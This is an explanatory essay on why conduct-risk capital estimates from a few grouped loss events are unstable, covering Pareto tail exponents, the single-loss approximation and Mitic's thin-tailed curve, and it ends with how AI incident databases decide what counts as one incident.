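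Mitic's later paper with Jiaqi Hu, *Estimation of value-at-risk for conduct risk losses*, has the same problem. Mitic and Hu say that value-at-risk is "inflated unacceptably" when the largest loss is extremely large and combines many smaller ones. But according to *Paper of the year*, they also acknowledge that there is "no objective standard" for the highest reasonable value. In one test they knew the right answer, £640 million, because they had generated the losses from a distribution they had chosen, whereas a bank does not know the distribution behind its real losses.

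A bank can roughly check the model's estimate against its exposure. It knows how many policies it has sold and what customers paid for them, so it can estimate the cost of refunding every buyer. If the model's estimate for one product is several times that cost, the bank has good reason to distrust the model's estimate. The check is weaker for conduct risk as a whole, because the next scandal may involve a product that nobody has complained about yet.

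## Why fat-tailed curves fitted to a few grouped events are unreliable

In the invented example of 30 equal groups, the 99.9% value-at-risk was £95 million, and no simulated event was larger than those on record. A bank that fits a fat-tailed curve to its grouped losses will simulate some events many times larger than any it has seen. Their size depends mainly on the tail exponent, which a bank cannot estimate well from 30 events.

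### What the tail exponent controls

The simplest fat-tailed curve is the Pareto distribution. It starts at a minimum size θ (theta), and the chance of a loss larger than x is:

P(loss > x) = (θ / x)^α

Here α (alpha) is the tail exponent. Doubling x divides the chance by 2^α, so the chance falls to a quarter if α is 2 and to a half if α is 1.

If the exponent is 1, the mean is infinite. Losses between £2 million and £4 million are half as common as losses between £1 million and £2 million but twice as large, so both ranges add the same amount to the mean. The range from £4 million to £8 million adds that amount again, as does each later doubling, so the total grows without limit. The same argument with squared losses shows that the variance is infinite at an exponent of 2. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (Chen and Wang, 2024) gives the general rule that the average of the nth power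 of the loss is infinite if the exponent is n or less.

Any real set of losses has a finite average, but if the underlying mean is infinite, that average never settles and tends to rise as the bank records more losses. With an exponent between 1 and 2, the average settles, but slowly. The variance is still infinite, so the variance formula for grouped payments doesn't help.

### Why one loss dominates the worst years

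When losses have a fat tail, the worst year in a thousand is usually a year with one very large loss. In *Understanding Operational Risk Capital Approximations*, Peters, Targino and Shevchenko (2013) explain how to use this to estimate capital more simply.

Suppose a bank has λ independent losses a year on average. For a very large x, the yearly total exceeds x about as often as the largest single loss does, and the chance of that is about λ × P(loss > x). The 99.9% value-at-risk is the x at which this chance equals 0.001, so:

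P(loss > x) = 0.001 / λ

The estimate is therefore roughly the severity curve's quantile at 1 − 0.001/λ, the size that one loss in 1,000λ exceeds. Modellers call this the single-loss approximation. It works for Pareto curves and for some curves with thinner tails, such as the lognormal (where the logarithm of the loss follows a bell curve), provided the yearly number of losses has a thin tail, as a Poisson count does.

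The approximation can be inaccurate for less extreme quantiles, and it ignores the other losses in the year. Peters and colleagues also give a more precise formula. When the count is Poisson and the mean loss is finite, this formula roughly adds the average annual loss to the approximation.

With six events a year, the bank needs to estimate the size that one event in 6,000 exceeds. On a Pareto curve with minimum θ and exponent α, that size is θ × 6,000^(1/α), and the mean is αθ/(α − 1). Suppose the events still average £6.33 million but now vary in size. If the exponent is 1.5, the minimum must be £2.11 million. The multiplier 6,000^(1/1.5) is about 330, so the estimate is about £700 million.

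An exponent of 1.2 requires a lower minimum, £1.06 million, but the multiplier rises to about 1,400 and the estimate to about £1,500 million. Adding the average yearly cost of £38 million changes neither estimate much. The higher estimate implies a single event equivalent to about 1.5 million refunds of £1,000 each, nearly eight times the £190 million that the bank in the example refunded over five years.

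An exponent of 1.6 would give an estimate of about £550 million, roughly 14 times the £39 million estimate for the ungrouped refunds. So a moderately fat tail is enough to produce a rise like the one Mitic reports, though his losses may have been quite different from these refunds.

If the mean stays at £6.33 million, no exponent gives more than about £1,600 million, because a lower exponent also requires a lower minimum. But the usual fitting method does not hold the mean fixed. The modeller chooses a minimum and estimates the exponent from the losses above it, and the mean then follows from those two numbers. The estimate is much more sensitive to the exponent in that case:

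| Tail exponent | Estimate if the mean stays at £6.33 million | Estimate if the minimum stays at £1.06 million |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | £245 million | £82 million |
| 1.5 | £700 million | £350 million |
| 1.2 | £1,500 million | £1,500 million |
| 1.0 | impossible, since the mean is infinite | £6,300 million |
| 0.8 | impossible, since the mean is infinite | £56,000 million |

Once a bank has fitted a fat-tailed curve, its capital figure depends far more on that curve's exponent than on how irregularly the events arrive. In the single-loss approximation, only the average number of events matters, so replacing the Poisson distribution with a more variable one makes almost no difference at very high quantiles. *Estimating Operational Risk Capital with Greater Accuracy, Precision, and Robustness* (2014) reports that the severity curve typically affects capital by orders of magnitude more than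 the frequency curve does.

### How uncertain the exponent is

The standard way to estimate the exponent is maximum likelihood, which chooses the value that makes the recorded losses most probable. For n losses above a known minimum θ, the estimate is n divided by the sum of the logarithms of the losses, each measured as a multiple of the minimum:

estimated α = n / Σ ln(loss / θ)

*Power-law distributions in empirical data* (Clauset, Shalizi and Newman, 2007) gives the standard error of the estimated tail exponent as the estimate divided by √n, where n is the number of events. (The paper's α is the tail exponent plus 1.) If 30 events give an estimate of 1.2, the standard error is 1.2/√30, or about 0.22, and the approximate 95% range is 0.77 to 1.63.

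With the minimum fixed at £1.06 million, the capital estimate is £220 million at the top of that range and £84 billion at the bottom, about 380 times as much. The larger figure is about twice what the whole British industry paid in compensation for PPI. An exact calculation for small samples reduces the ratio to about 250. Even within one standard error either way, the estimate runs from about £485 million to £7.5 billion.

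Part of the range for the exponent lies below 1, where the mean is infinite. *Estimation of Operational Risk Capital Charge under Parameter Uncertainty* (2009) gives a formula for the probability of each possible exponent given the data. If the modeller starts with no preference between exponents, 30 events with an estimated exponent of 1.2 leave about a 14% chance that the true exponent is 1 or less. Any nonzero chance of this makes the predicted average yearly loss infinite. The modeller can avoid this only by assuming from the start that the exponent is above 1.

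In practice, a bank may simply enter 1.2 into its simulation and report £1,500 million. *Bayesian Extreme Value Theory with Hawkes-AR-Gumbel Dependence for Extreme CVaR Estimation* (2026) criticises maximum likelihood fits to the tail for this, because they give a single estimate and ignore its uncertainty.

More data would narrow the 95% range, but the bank would need about 1,700 events to bring the two ends within a factor of two of each other. At six events a year, that would take about 280 years, and the bank's products and sales practices would have changed greatly by then.

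*Data and uncertainty in extreme risks* (2017) gives a related limit for expected shortfall, the average loss in years when losses exceed a chosen quantile. A modeller using a Pareto model and N observations generally cannot estimate expected shortfall reliably for probabilities below some constant divided by N. Mignola (2010), in *Challenges in measuring operational risks from loss data*, considered whether banks had enough loss data to meet the 99.9% standard and called many of the problems insurmountable.

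Grouping leaves the bank far fewer points for estimating the curve, and the bank still has to extrapolate just as far. If all 190,000 refunds followed a Pareto curve with an exponent of 1.2, the top of the 95% range for the capital estimate would be only about 14% above the bottom. Real refunds would not follow such a curve, since nobody gets back thousands of times the price of a policy, but the comparison shows how much precision the bank loses by fitting the curve to only 30 points.

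### One event more or less

With so few points, removing a single event can change the result. Suppose the largest of the 30 events cost £53 million, or 50 times the minimum. If the bank removes it from the data, for example because it has stopped selling the product involved, the estimated exponent rises from 1.2 to about 1.38, and the capital estimate falls from about £1,500 million to about £580 million.

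Now suppose the bank keeps the event but decides that it was two separate scandals of £26.5 million each. The capital estimate rises to about £2,500 million, though one might expect splitting a loss to lower it. It rises because the formula is now fitted to two large events instead of one, which lowers the exponent to about 1.13.

When a bank fits a Pareto curve with a fixed minimum, more grouping can raise or lower its capital estimate. Grouping 190,000 refunds into 30 events raises the estimate enormously, but merging two of those 30 events can lower it. A risk manager choosing between two reasonable grouping rules could not easily predict which would give the higher estimate.

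### The missing small losses

Mitic explains the high estimates differently. He argues that a set of grouped losses is effectively the tail of a distribution with a "missing body", because grouping combines the small payments into a few large totals. A fat-tailed curve fitted to those totals then extrapolates beyond losses that are already extreme, into what he calls "the tail of a tail".

He also found that, with such data, the fitting software's maximum likelihood search sometimes failed to converge or converged on values that were clearly wrong. This usually happened because very different curves fitted the few points almost equally well.

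The description isn't quite right mathematically. A grouped loss is a sum of payments, not one of the largest payments, so 30 grouped losses are a complete sample of events under the bank's grouping rule and can have a body of their own. In one of Mitic's three examples, the losses range from about a thousandth of the mean to 13 times the mean. The body would be missing if the bank recorded only major scandals and left out small failures that affected a few dozen customers.

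Small losses would also be less useful than they seem. Clauset and colleagues recommend discarding everything below the minimum at which the Pareto shape begins, because including it biases the estimated exponent. The bank also has to estimate that minimum, and in their tests good estimates took about 1,000 observations in the tail. The calculations above treat the minimum as known, so they understate the bank's uncertainty.

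The bank doesn't know that the curve is a Pareto, either. Clauset and colleagues drew samples from a Pareto, a lognormal and an exponential, which has a thinner tail than the lognormal. They kept only values above a minimum and tested whether each sample could have come from a Pareto. With 100 observations or fewer, the test on average did not rule out a Pareto for any of the three. As a rule of thumb, they suggest using at least 50 observations to estimate the exponent, even when the data do follow a Pareto.

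A numerical example shows how much the choice of curve matters. A modeller can start with a lognormal curve whose logarithm has a standard deviation of 2, keep only the part above £1.06 million, and position the curve so that losses above that minimum have the same average logarithm as losses from a Pareto curve with an exponent of 1.2. The maximum likelihood formula would then give roughly the same exponent for typical data from either curve.

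But one event in 6,000 exceeds about £210 million on the lognormal curve and about £1,500 million on the Pareto curve. The main visible difference between the curves is that the logarithms of the losses vary about 11% less under the lognormal. With 30 events from the Pareto curve, the estimate of that variation is uncertain by about a quarter, so the bank could hardly tell the two curves apart.

Clauset and colleagues warn that two curves can look the same over the range of the data but, when extrapolated, lead to enormously different conclusions about rare events such as major earthquakes. They recommend a test that compares the two curves directly, partly because it can show that neither fits significantly better. A bank with 30 events should expect that result most of the time, but it still has to put one number in its accounts.

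According to *On the Selection of Loss Severity Distributions to Model Operational Risk* (2021), capital under the loss distribution approach can be unstable from one year to the next because banks switch to different severity curves.

### How small harms can produce a real fat tail

The fat tail may still be real. Grouped events can have one even if no individual harm is large, provided that the number of harms per event varies enough.

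Suppose an event consists of N refunds that average £1,000, with a standard deviation of £1,000. If N is 100,000, the event costs £100 million on average, and its standard deviation is only about £316,000, or 0.3%. The sizes of the refunds average out almost completely, so an event costs more than £100 million essentially when it involves more than 100,000 refunds. If μ is the average harm, then for large x:

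P(event > x) ≈ P(N > x / μ)

Suppose N has a Pareto tail with an exponent of 1.2. The cost of an event then has a fat tail with the same exponent, even though no customer receives more than a few thousand pounds.

Robert and Segers, in *Tails of random sums of a heavy-tailed number of light-tailed terms*, prove when this approximation holds. In their model, the harms in an event are independent draws from one distribution. Besides some technical requirements on both tails, the main condition concerns how quickly very large harms become rare:

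- If the number of harms has a finite mean and does not depend on their sizes, the chance that one harm exceeds x must become negligible compared with the chance that N exceeds x.
- If the number and the sizes may depend on each other in any way, x times the chance that one harm exceeds x must become negligible by the same comparison.

Refunds with an upper limit easily meet both versions. Robert and Segers mention earthquake insurance as an application, because one earthquake can cause a very large number of claims of limited size. If individual harms have a fatter tail than N, the single-loss approximation applies instead, and the worst events each contain one enormous harm.

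The assumption that sizes are independent may fail for mis-selling, because a court ruling can raise every refund in an event at once. A ruling that at most doubles the refunds makes the worst events more expensive but doesn't change the exponent.

Whether N has a fat tail depends on how failures spread. Suppose the number of customers affected by a flaw doubles each year until the flaw is found, and half of the remaining flaws are found each year. The chance that a flaw lasts t years is 1/2^t, and by then it has reached 2^t times its starting number of customers. The chance of reaching a given number of customers therefore halves each time that number doubles, which means an exponent of 1 and an infinite mean. If three-quarters of the remaining flaws were found each year, the exponent would be 2.

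Growth like this has to stop when the bank runs out of customers. If the bank had sold only 500,000 policies, refunds averaging £1,000 could not total more than about £500 million, a third of the estimate from the Pareto curve with an exponent of 1.2. The curve might describe events of moderate size very well and still be wrong about the one-in-a-thousand year.

The grouping rule affects the tail of N as well. If a bank splits every scandal by region and year, no event can include more refunds than one region makes in a year. The exponent the bank estimates will partly depend on how it drew those boundaries.

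Using the individual payments instead would not solve the problem. With 190,000 refunds, the bank can estimate the size of a refund very precisely, but it can't tell how many refunds a single failure can cause unless somebody records which refunds belong to the same failure. Even with those records, it has only 30 observations of the number of refunds per failure, however many customers it paid.

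### Evidence from real operational losses

The best-known estimates come from a survey of banks for the Basel Committee. *The Modelling of Operational Risk* (Moscadelli, 2004) analysed more than 47,000 losses from 89 banks, divided into eight business lines. According to Chen and Wang, the tail exponents ranged from 0.7 to 1.2, and six of the eight were below 1, which implies an infinite mean. Only two were significantly below 1 at the 95% level, so even with this large dataset it was unclear for most business lines whether the mean was infinite.

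*A multivariate piecing-together approach with an application to operational loss data* (2012) later found similar exponents, about 1.22 and 0.98, by fitting curves to two series of losses. Expected shortfall is finite for the first series but infinite for the second. The gap between the two exponents is only slightly larger than the standard error of a bank's estimate from 30 events.

When the exponent is below 1, merging two banks can raise their estimated capital above the sum of their separate estimates. In the single-loss approximation, the estimate is proportional to λ^(1/α), where λ is the number of losses a year and α is the exponent. Suppose two identical banks merge, each with an exponent of 0.8 and a capital estimate of £1 billion. The merged bank has twice as many losses a year, so its estimate is 2^1.25 times as high, or about £2.4 billion. That is about £400 million more than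 the two separate estimates combined, although neither business has changed.

Cirillo and Taleb (2016), in *Expected shortfall estimation for apparently infinite-mean models of operational risk*, argue that these means only look infinite. They point out that a bank worth $10 billion cannot lose more than that, so a $15 billion loss would have the same effect on it as complete ruin. The limit is so far beyond the recorded losses that it does not show up in the data.

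Chen and Wang agree that the amount of money in the world is finite, but they defend infinite-mean models because these often fit the data better. They warn that imposing a limit can give varying or even misleading results. Peters, Shevchenko and colleagues (2011) deliberately chose infinite-mean models in *Analytic Loss Distributional Approach Models for Operational Risk* to represent rare losses that could ruin a bank.

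Cirillo and Taleb are surely right about the mean. But their limit is less useful for the 99.9% figure, because it changes that figure only if the estimate exceeds the value of the bank. It would not help a large bank decide between £220 million and £7.5 billion.

Estimates of tail risk also depend on the fitting method. In *Robust Estimation of Operational Risk*, Horbenko, Ruckdeschel and Bae (2011) applied four methods to the same 500 large asset management losses from a database of publicly reported cases. All four implied an infinite mean, with exponents between about 0.66 and 0.78. The highest estimate of the 99.9% value-at-risk was nearly 50% higher than the lowest.

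That spread arose even though the estimates used far more data than a typical bank has for conduct risk and needed very little extrapolation. The average firm in the database had only 0.012 such losses a year, so about one recorded loss in twelve exceeded the 99.9% level. For a bank with six events a year, the same difference in exponents would change the estimate about eightfold.

Horbenko and colleagues also warn that adding one extremely large or small loss can change the maximum likelihood estimate considerably, even if that loss is irrelevant to the future. Their preferred methods limit the influence of each observation, so the estimate would change only slightly. But they acknowledge that nobody can say for certain whether an extreme loss is an irrelevant outlier or a sign of future losses. For a bank whose largest event is PPI, that judgement may matter more than the choice of method.

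Cirillo and Taleb are less worried about errors in the data. They say that the estimated exponent barely changes unless the largest observations change completely. This should somewhat reassure a bank that has misrecorded a few losses, but grouping does change the largest observations completely.

A few large losses can also distort a curve's fit to ordinary ones. In *Modeling and estimating skewed and heavy-tailed populations via unsupervised mixture models* (2025), a generalised Pareto curve fitted most of the operational losses at the Italian bank UniCredit poorly, probably because a handful of very large losses had given the curve an extremely fat tail. The largest loss was €7 million, and only 17 exceeded €500,000.

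Some instability would remain even if banks stopped fitting curves. *Should the advanced measurement approach be replaced with the standardized measurement approach* (2016) examined the first version of the Basel Committee's standard formula, which used a bank's past losses directly. For banks with very fat-tailed losses, capital in some years could reach three to four times its long-term average. When a single event can cost more than all the others combined, a bank's loss record changes abruptly in the year such an event enters or leaves it.

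## Attempts to repair the estimate

Mitic responded to the high estimates by no longer fitting fat-tailed curves to grouped losses. Other methods limit the largest loss, split it into parts, or keep the individual payments and model what links them. Each method adds an assumption about future losses that a few recorded events can't confirm.

### A curve with a very thin tail

Mitic first tried the Normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, but still found the capital estimates unreasonably large. He then replaced the square in its formula with a fourth power. For losses above zero, the density (the relative chance of a loss of size x) is proportional to:

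exp(−x⁴ / 2s⁴)

The modeller fits the scale s to the data. At twice s, the density is about 1/3,000 of its peak, and at three times s it is practically zero.

With six events a year, capital under a fat-tailed curve depends mainly on the size that only one event in 6,000 exceeds. That size is about 235 times the average event on the Pareto curve with a tail exponent of 1.2, but only 3.2 times the average on Mitic's curve. If events average £6.33 million, as in the invented example, it is about £1,500 million on the Pareto curve and about £20 million on Mitic's.

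Maximum likelihood searches were unreliable on such data, so Mitic fitted the curve another way. He sorted the n losses and gave the i-th smallest a cumulative probability of (i − 0.5)/n. He plotted these values against the curve's probability of a loss up to that size, and chose the s that left the smallest area between the points and the diagonal, where the two probabilities are equal. A perfect fit would leave an area close to zero.

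He applied the curve to twelve sets of 7 to 40 grouped losses. It gave a lower capital estimate than the Normal curve in eleven of them. Seven of the sets show the range of results (amounts in millions of euros):

| Set | Grouped losses | Total | Largest loss | 99.9% value-at-risk, thin-tailed curve | 99.9% value-at-risk, Normal curve | Area (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29 | 1,877 | not given | 539 | 1,826 | 0.110 |
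| 3 | 33 | 3,059 | 1,208 | 504 | 3,046 | 0.098 |
| 4 | 17 | 2,287 | not given | 1,670 | 1,729 | 0.031 |
| 5 | 29 | 3,438 | not given | 1,390 | 2,412 | 0.036 |
| 8 | 13 | 2,329 | not given | 1,618 | 2,099 | 0.040 |
| 9 | 15 | 787 | 264 | 171 | 872 | 0.094 |
| 10 | 7 | 642 | 362 | 1,277 | 1,100 | 0.240 |

Mitic considers the curve a good fit for every set except set 10, where he calls it clearly inadequate. But only sets 4, 5 and 8 meet his 5% limit, an area below 0.068, and they have the three highest thin-tailed estimates of the twelve sets. The curve's largest reductions in capital compared with the Normal are in sets where it does not meet that limit.

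### Checking the thin-tailed curve against its own data

Mitic plots three sets of losses as histograms and gives the largest and average loss for each, but he doesn't say which rows of his results they correspond to. The averages are €92.7 million, €52.5 million and €91.7 million. Dividing each set's total by its number of losses gives exactly these averages for sets 3, 9 and 10 only.

The histograms cover five years, so the losses in set 3 average €612 million a year. The thin-tailed model's estimate for a one-in-a-thousand year, €504 million, is less than that average. The largest single loss was more than twice the estimate. In set 9, the largest loss of €264 million also exceeded the model's estimate of €171 million. If the model were right, the chance of seeing such a year in five years of data would be about one in 200 for each set.

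Working backwards from the capital estimates gives an average loss on the fitted curve of about €28 million for set 3 and €15 million for set 9, less than a third of the actual averages. For set 4, which has the best fit, the same calculation gives about €137 million against an actual average of €135 million, assuming that those losses also cover five years. So the model can reproduce the average loss when the curve fits, but it falls far short in the two sets where it gives such low capital estimates.

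The fitting method explains much of this. Once a loss lies far beyond the bulk of the curve, the curve's probability of a loss up to that size is almost exactly 1, so making the loss even larger barely moves its point in the square. If the largest loss in set 3 had been €200 million instead of €1,208 million, the fitted curve and the capital estimate would have been practically the same.

Maximum likelihood would have given a very different answer. For this curve it needs no search, because there is an exact formula:

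s⁴ = 2 × (average of the fourth powers of the losses)

In set 3, the €1,208 million loss alone makes s at least €599 million, which puts the capital estimate at about €6,300 million or more. That is more than twelve times the published figure and about twice the Normal estimate. The thin tail therefore doesn't guarantee a low estimate, and the low published figure depends on a fitting method that barely takes the size of the largest loss into account.

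Mitic looked for a new curve because fat-tailed ones gave values that were "intuitively unacceptably high". If a modeller keeps changing the curve until the answer looks reasonable, the result mainly reflects what the modeller expected. A bank could legitimately leave out its largest loss if that loss came from a scandal that cannot recur, but it should then say so and defend the exclusion.

Mitic defends the curve by saying that its estimates agree with earlier results from ungrouped losses and with projected conduct losses for the following year. Neither comparison is persuasive, because the ungrouped estimates don't account for common causes and a projection describes an expected year, not an extreme one.

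He also notes that a supervisor can require extra capital if a contrived method produces too low a figure. He uses this to argue against even thinner curves, which he calls extreme overfitting, and prefers a simpler curve with a higher, more prudent estimate. Using a power of 100 instead of 4 reduced capital by only about 8% on average in eleven of the sets. The supervisor's authority is a safeguard, but deciding how much capital to add requires another estimate of the same tail.

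Mitic (2023), in *Reasonableness and Correctness for Operational Value-at-Risk*, later proposed a rule for judging such figures. With five years of data, the 99.9% value-at-risk should be roughly half the total recorded losses, and a bank can accept anything from 0.2 times the total, which is the average annual loss, to the full total. By this rule, the thin-tailed estimate for set 3 is too low, at 0.16 times the total, and the one for set 10 is too high, at about twice the total. But the rule is meant for much larger samples than these.

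The upper limit can also rule out a correct estimate. Mitic generated 500 losses from a lognormal distribution and fitted 14 types of curve to them. The estimates ranged from $8.2 million to more than $7 quadrillion. The lognormal curve fitted best and gave $133.9 million, close to the true value of about $130 million. That true value comes from applying the single-loss approximation to the original distribution and adding an average year's losses.

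The recorded losses totalled only $75.6 million, so the rule rejects the lognormal estimate and favours a Weibull curve's $34.3 million, about a quarter of the true value. Mitic's *Credible value-at-risk* sets a higher ceiling of 7.33 times average yearly losses. That is about $111 million for this sample, which would still rule out the true value.

### Capping the largest loss

A bank can also keep its fat-tailed curve but simulate no losses above a fixed limit. Szendrey, Szini and Tomsics (2018), in *Regulatory Focus on Conduct Risk*, tested how much such limits matter. They worked at Hungary's central bank and had access to the internal models of three Hungarian banks, all of which had huge losses when new laws required relief for people with foreign currency loans.

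When they added this loss to the data but left any existing limits unchanged, the capital estimates barely changed. When they raised the limit to the size of the loss, capital almost doubled at one bank, rose more than 2.5 times at another, and nearly 7.5 times at the third. The limit mattered much more than whether the curve had been fitted to the new loss. A supervisor can at least see and challenge a limit more easily than a fitting method that has a similar effect.

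The central bank told banks to leave the loss out of the part of the model based on past data. It considered the loss a single event that would presumably not recur. It also thought that counting the loss would be unfair to banks with internal models, because the simpler capital formulas ignored such losses, but this second reason does not concern the risk itself.

Banks were instead supposed to cover such events through scenario analysis, in which experts estimate how often an event could happen and how much it could cost. Szendrey and colleagues compared the two approaches for one bank's other conduct losses. Fitting curves to past losses produced a capital requirement equal to 10.9% of the bank's total for operational risk, before any allowance for diversification, while a scenario produced 4.6%.

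The lower figure follows almost directly from the scenario's assumptions. The analysts assumed one event every ten years and a 1% chance that an event would exceed the bank's largest recorded conduct loss, which gives a one-in-a-thousand chance per year of a loss above that size. The 99.9% estimate is therefore close to the largest past loss. This may be a sensible amount of capital, but the simulation adds almost no evidence for it.

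### Splitting the largest loss into parts

Mitic's later work with Hu keeps a conventional curve but splits the loss that dominates the data into smaller ones. Banks usually cannot do this from their records. *Paper of the year* explains that a bank pays customers from a current set of provisions rather than a single one, so it often cannot trace which payments belong to which entry in its accounts.

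Mitic and Hu therefore split the largest loss into artificial parts. They assume that this loss is a provision covering an unknown number of payments and that the sizes of the parts follow a lognormal distribution. They estimate that distribution with pseudo-marginal Markov chain Monte Carlo, a method that explores possible parameter values in random steps and uses simulation to estimate probabilities that cannot be calculated exactly. They then calculate the 99.9% value-at-risk from the enlarged dataset and repeat the process with different numbers of parts.

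Mitic and Hu tested the method on four sets of Santander losses, data from ORX and a synthetic sample. In almost all of them, the estimate varied widely at first and then settled, usually once the number of parts reached 3,000 to 5,000. The four Santander sets settled on the same value, which they attribute to the sets' shared risk profile. The results are sensitive to the starting conditions, and a calculation with 4,000 parts can take more than two hours.

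An estimate can be stable and still be wrong. Suppose a bank has had one £190 million scandal in five years and no other losses. Counted as a single event, the scandal gives a 99.9% value-at-risk of £570 million. If the bank instead splits it into 4,000 equal losses that arrive independently, an average of 800 a year, the estimate falls to about £42 million. Splitting it further would bring the estimate closer to £38 million, the average yearly loss. The estimate settles because the calculation assumes the losses are independent and therefore average out, which may not be true of the real payments.

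Mitic and Hu split the loss into parts of different sizes, so their estimates need not fall that far. But they then apply conventional modelling, which treats the parts as separate losses. This brings back the assumption that PPI refunds arrive independently, which the surge in complaints before the 2019 deadline contradicts.

They also show how the method can fail. When they removed the largest loss from the synthetic sample and split the largest remaining one, the estimate was £92 million, although the true value was £640 million. They call this a misuse, because no single extreme loss dominated the remaining data, and say only the user's judgement can prevent it. A bank that has not yet had its worst scandal may have data similar to the reduced sample.

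### Modelling causes and harms separately

A bank can keep every payment as a separate record and still represent the fact that payments arrive together. The Basel Committee's 2010 draft allowed this as an alternative to grouping. The model simulates each year in three steps:

1. Draw the number of causes that produce harm in the year.
2. For each cause, draw the number of harms, M.
3. For each harm, draw a size, and add up all the sizes.

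Actuaries have long used the first two steps to model insurance claims. *The compound class*, an appendix to an actuarial textbook, calls the distribution of the number of causes the "primary distribution" and the distribution of harms per cause the "secondary distribution."

Suppose the number of causes follows a Poisson distribution with an average of ν (nu) a year. Harms have mean size μ and standard deviation σ, and their sizes are independent of each other and of M. If E[M] is the average number of harms per cause and E[M²] the average of its square, the yearly total has:

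Mean = ν × E[M] × μ

Variance = ν × (E[M²] × μ² + E[M] × σ²)

This formula is the earlier one for equal groups, with the group size k replaced by E[M²]/E[M]. That ratio is the average size of the group that a randomly chosen harm belongs to, so large groups count for more. In the invented example, 30 equal groups contain 6,333 refunds each. If one group instead contains two-fifths of all 190,000 refunds, the ratio rises to about 32,800. The standard deviation of the yearly total then rises from £15.5 million to about £35 million.

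If the model reuses the recorded group sizes, it gives essentially the same 99.9% estimates as grouping: £95 million for the equal groups and about £240 million for the unequal ones. Keeping the payments separate doesn't lower the estimate by itself, but it lets a modeller use evidence about how many people one failure can reach, which a list of grouped amounts doesn't contain.

Exposure is the most useful evidence of this kind. If a single flaw can affect at most 500,000 policies and refunds average £1,000, the 99.9% value-at-risk from the Pareto curve with an exponent of 1.2 falls from about £1,500 million to a little over £500 million.

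The limit also makes the uncertain exponent less important. Without the limit, the 95% range for the exponent led to estimates between £220 million and £84 billion. The limit lowers the upper end to a little over £1 billion, which represents two flaws in the same year that each reach every customer. The highest estimate is still about five times the lowest, down from 380 times. The limit is also a cap, but the bank can justify it from its sales records, although it depends on a guess about which products the next scandal could involve.

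One cause can also produce several kinds of loss, such as refunds, fines and legal fees. In *Common Poisson Shock Models*, Lindskog and McNeil set out a general framework in which a shared shock can link the numbers of losses of different types and also their sizes. The link between sizes matters for mis-selling because a court ruling can bring in more claims and raise the payment on each one, and a model with independent sizes would miss part of that effect.

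To estimate such a model directly, a bank needs to record the cause, date and size of each harm, and the number of customers exposed to each cause. It must also include failures that harmed only a few people, or it will overestimate how far a typical failure spreads. Operational loss records often lack the cause. *Parameter estimation of a Levy copula* (2012) describes the shared shocks behind banks' losses as typically unknown, and develops a way to estimate the dependence between two loss categories from the sizes of the losses, without knowing which losses share a cause.

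The same paper criticises the common practice of linking the monthly totals of two loss categories with a copula, a function that describes how variables move together. A bank generally can't derive a copula for yearly losses from one for monthly losses, and merging two categories changes the type of model. A model built on shared shocks avoids both problems, so its results depend less on how the bank groups its data.

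Even perfect records would contain few causes. *The Common Shock Model for Correlated Insurance Losses* (2007) uses data from several insurers to estimate the size of shared shocks. Banks could pool their records too, provided they defined causes the same way. *Modeling discrete common-shock risks through matrix distributions* (Bladt, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) applies a newer model to insurance claims. Such models allow more flexible links between two counts, but they don't increase the number of shocks on record.

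A bank can at least include this uncertainty in its estimate. Shevchenko describes a simulation that draws new parameter values for each simulated year from the range the data support, then uses them to simulate the losses. In one of his examples, ignoring parameter uncertainty biased the 99.9% figure by about 10% even with 40 years of data, or around 400 losses. With 30 causes, the effect could be far larger.

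Another option is to model how the failure happens. *A structural model for estimating losses* does this for the mis-selling of packaged bank accounts, which combine a current account with extras such as insurance. It uses a Bayesian network, which models how causes change the probability of an event, to estimate how often mis-selling occurs. To estimate the cost, it uses system dynamics, which simulates how a process develops over time.

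A model that links losses to their causes can show how better controls would change the risk, which a curve fitted to past losses cannot. But a bank has to estimate many separate links, and a few past scandals provide little evidence for checking them.

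## How AI incident databases and laws draw the boundary of one incident

A model that separates causes from harms needs a record of which harms share a cause. For AI, the closest substitutes are a few public databases, which people and software compile mostly from news reports. None of them uses the banks' grouping rule, and their rules differ so much that the same episode can count as one incident in one database and eleven in another.

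### Reports, incidents and variants

The AI Incident Database (AIID) opened to the public in November 2020. Anyone can submit an article or court filing, and human editors decide whether it belongs to an existing record or needs a new one. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, set out the rules that editors have followed since October 2026. They define three terms:

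- A report is a source document, such as a news article or a regulator's notice.
- An incident is a specific event or traceable episode in which an AI system plays an important part in alleged harm or near harm.
- A variant is a distinct incident that involves the same system as a known incident, with substantially similar causes and harms.

Near harm means that something outside the system prevented the damage. For example, a bank employee might stop a customer from sending money to a scammer who has cloned a relative's voice.

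A new report about a known event goes into the existing record. If a robotaxi blocks an ambulance and a regulator later investigates, the regulator's notice doesn't count as a second incident. The same applies to lawsuits, recalls, apologies and newly discovered victims. Banks similarly record the refunds, legal fees and fines from a mis-selling scandal under one entry.

But the bank's entry grows as the costs come in, while the AIID's standard fields don't include the number of people harmed or the amount of money lost. An editor can mention these figures in the description, but an incident adds one to the total whether it has one victim or a million.

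These rules would partly settle how to count the earlier example, in which a pharmacy chatbot gave 3,000 customers the wrong dose and 12 were hospitalised as a result. Most of the 3,000 answers would not count as incidents, because a wrong answer that nobody relies on is normally a product error or an "issue", the database's term for a harm that has yet to occur or be detected. The 12 hospital admissions would probably count as one incident, because they came from one faulty update over one weekend.

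If the same update also harmed customers at four other pharmacy chains, an editor could treat those cases as variants or as four more incidents. The rules allow separate incidents when combining the cases would hide differences in who was involved, where the harm happened or how institutions responded.

### Why the database introduced variants

McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022) proposed the variant in *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* because some AI systems could produce more incidents than editors could process. By then the database held more than 300 incidents and 2,000 reports.

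McGregor and colleagues gave the example of facial recognition at checkpoints run by Israeli security forces. The database had received at least nine reports about these systems, but no report of a Palestinian whom the software had misidentified, so the editors had not yet recorded an incident. They asked what would happen if somebody reported every misidentification. Each new incident takes an editor's time and leads to more work investigating and classifying it.

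Under their proposal, the first misidentification would be the incident and later ones would be variants. Each variant would have its own number, appended to the incident's, so researchers could still cite it. If the software misidentified 500 people, the database would hold one incident and 499 variants. They expected the same approach to work for text and image generators, which can repeat a failure thousands of times.

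The current definition makes it easier to group two events under one incident because it accepts substantially similar causative factors, whereas the 2022 definition required the same ones. However, if the system involved in either event is unidentified, the guide recommends linking the two as related incidents instead.

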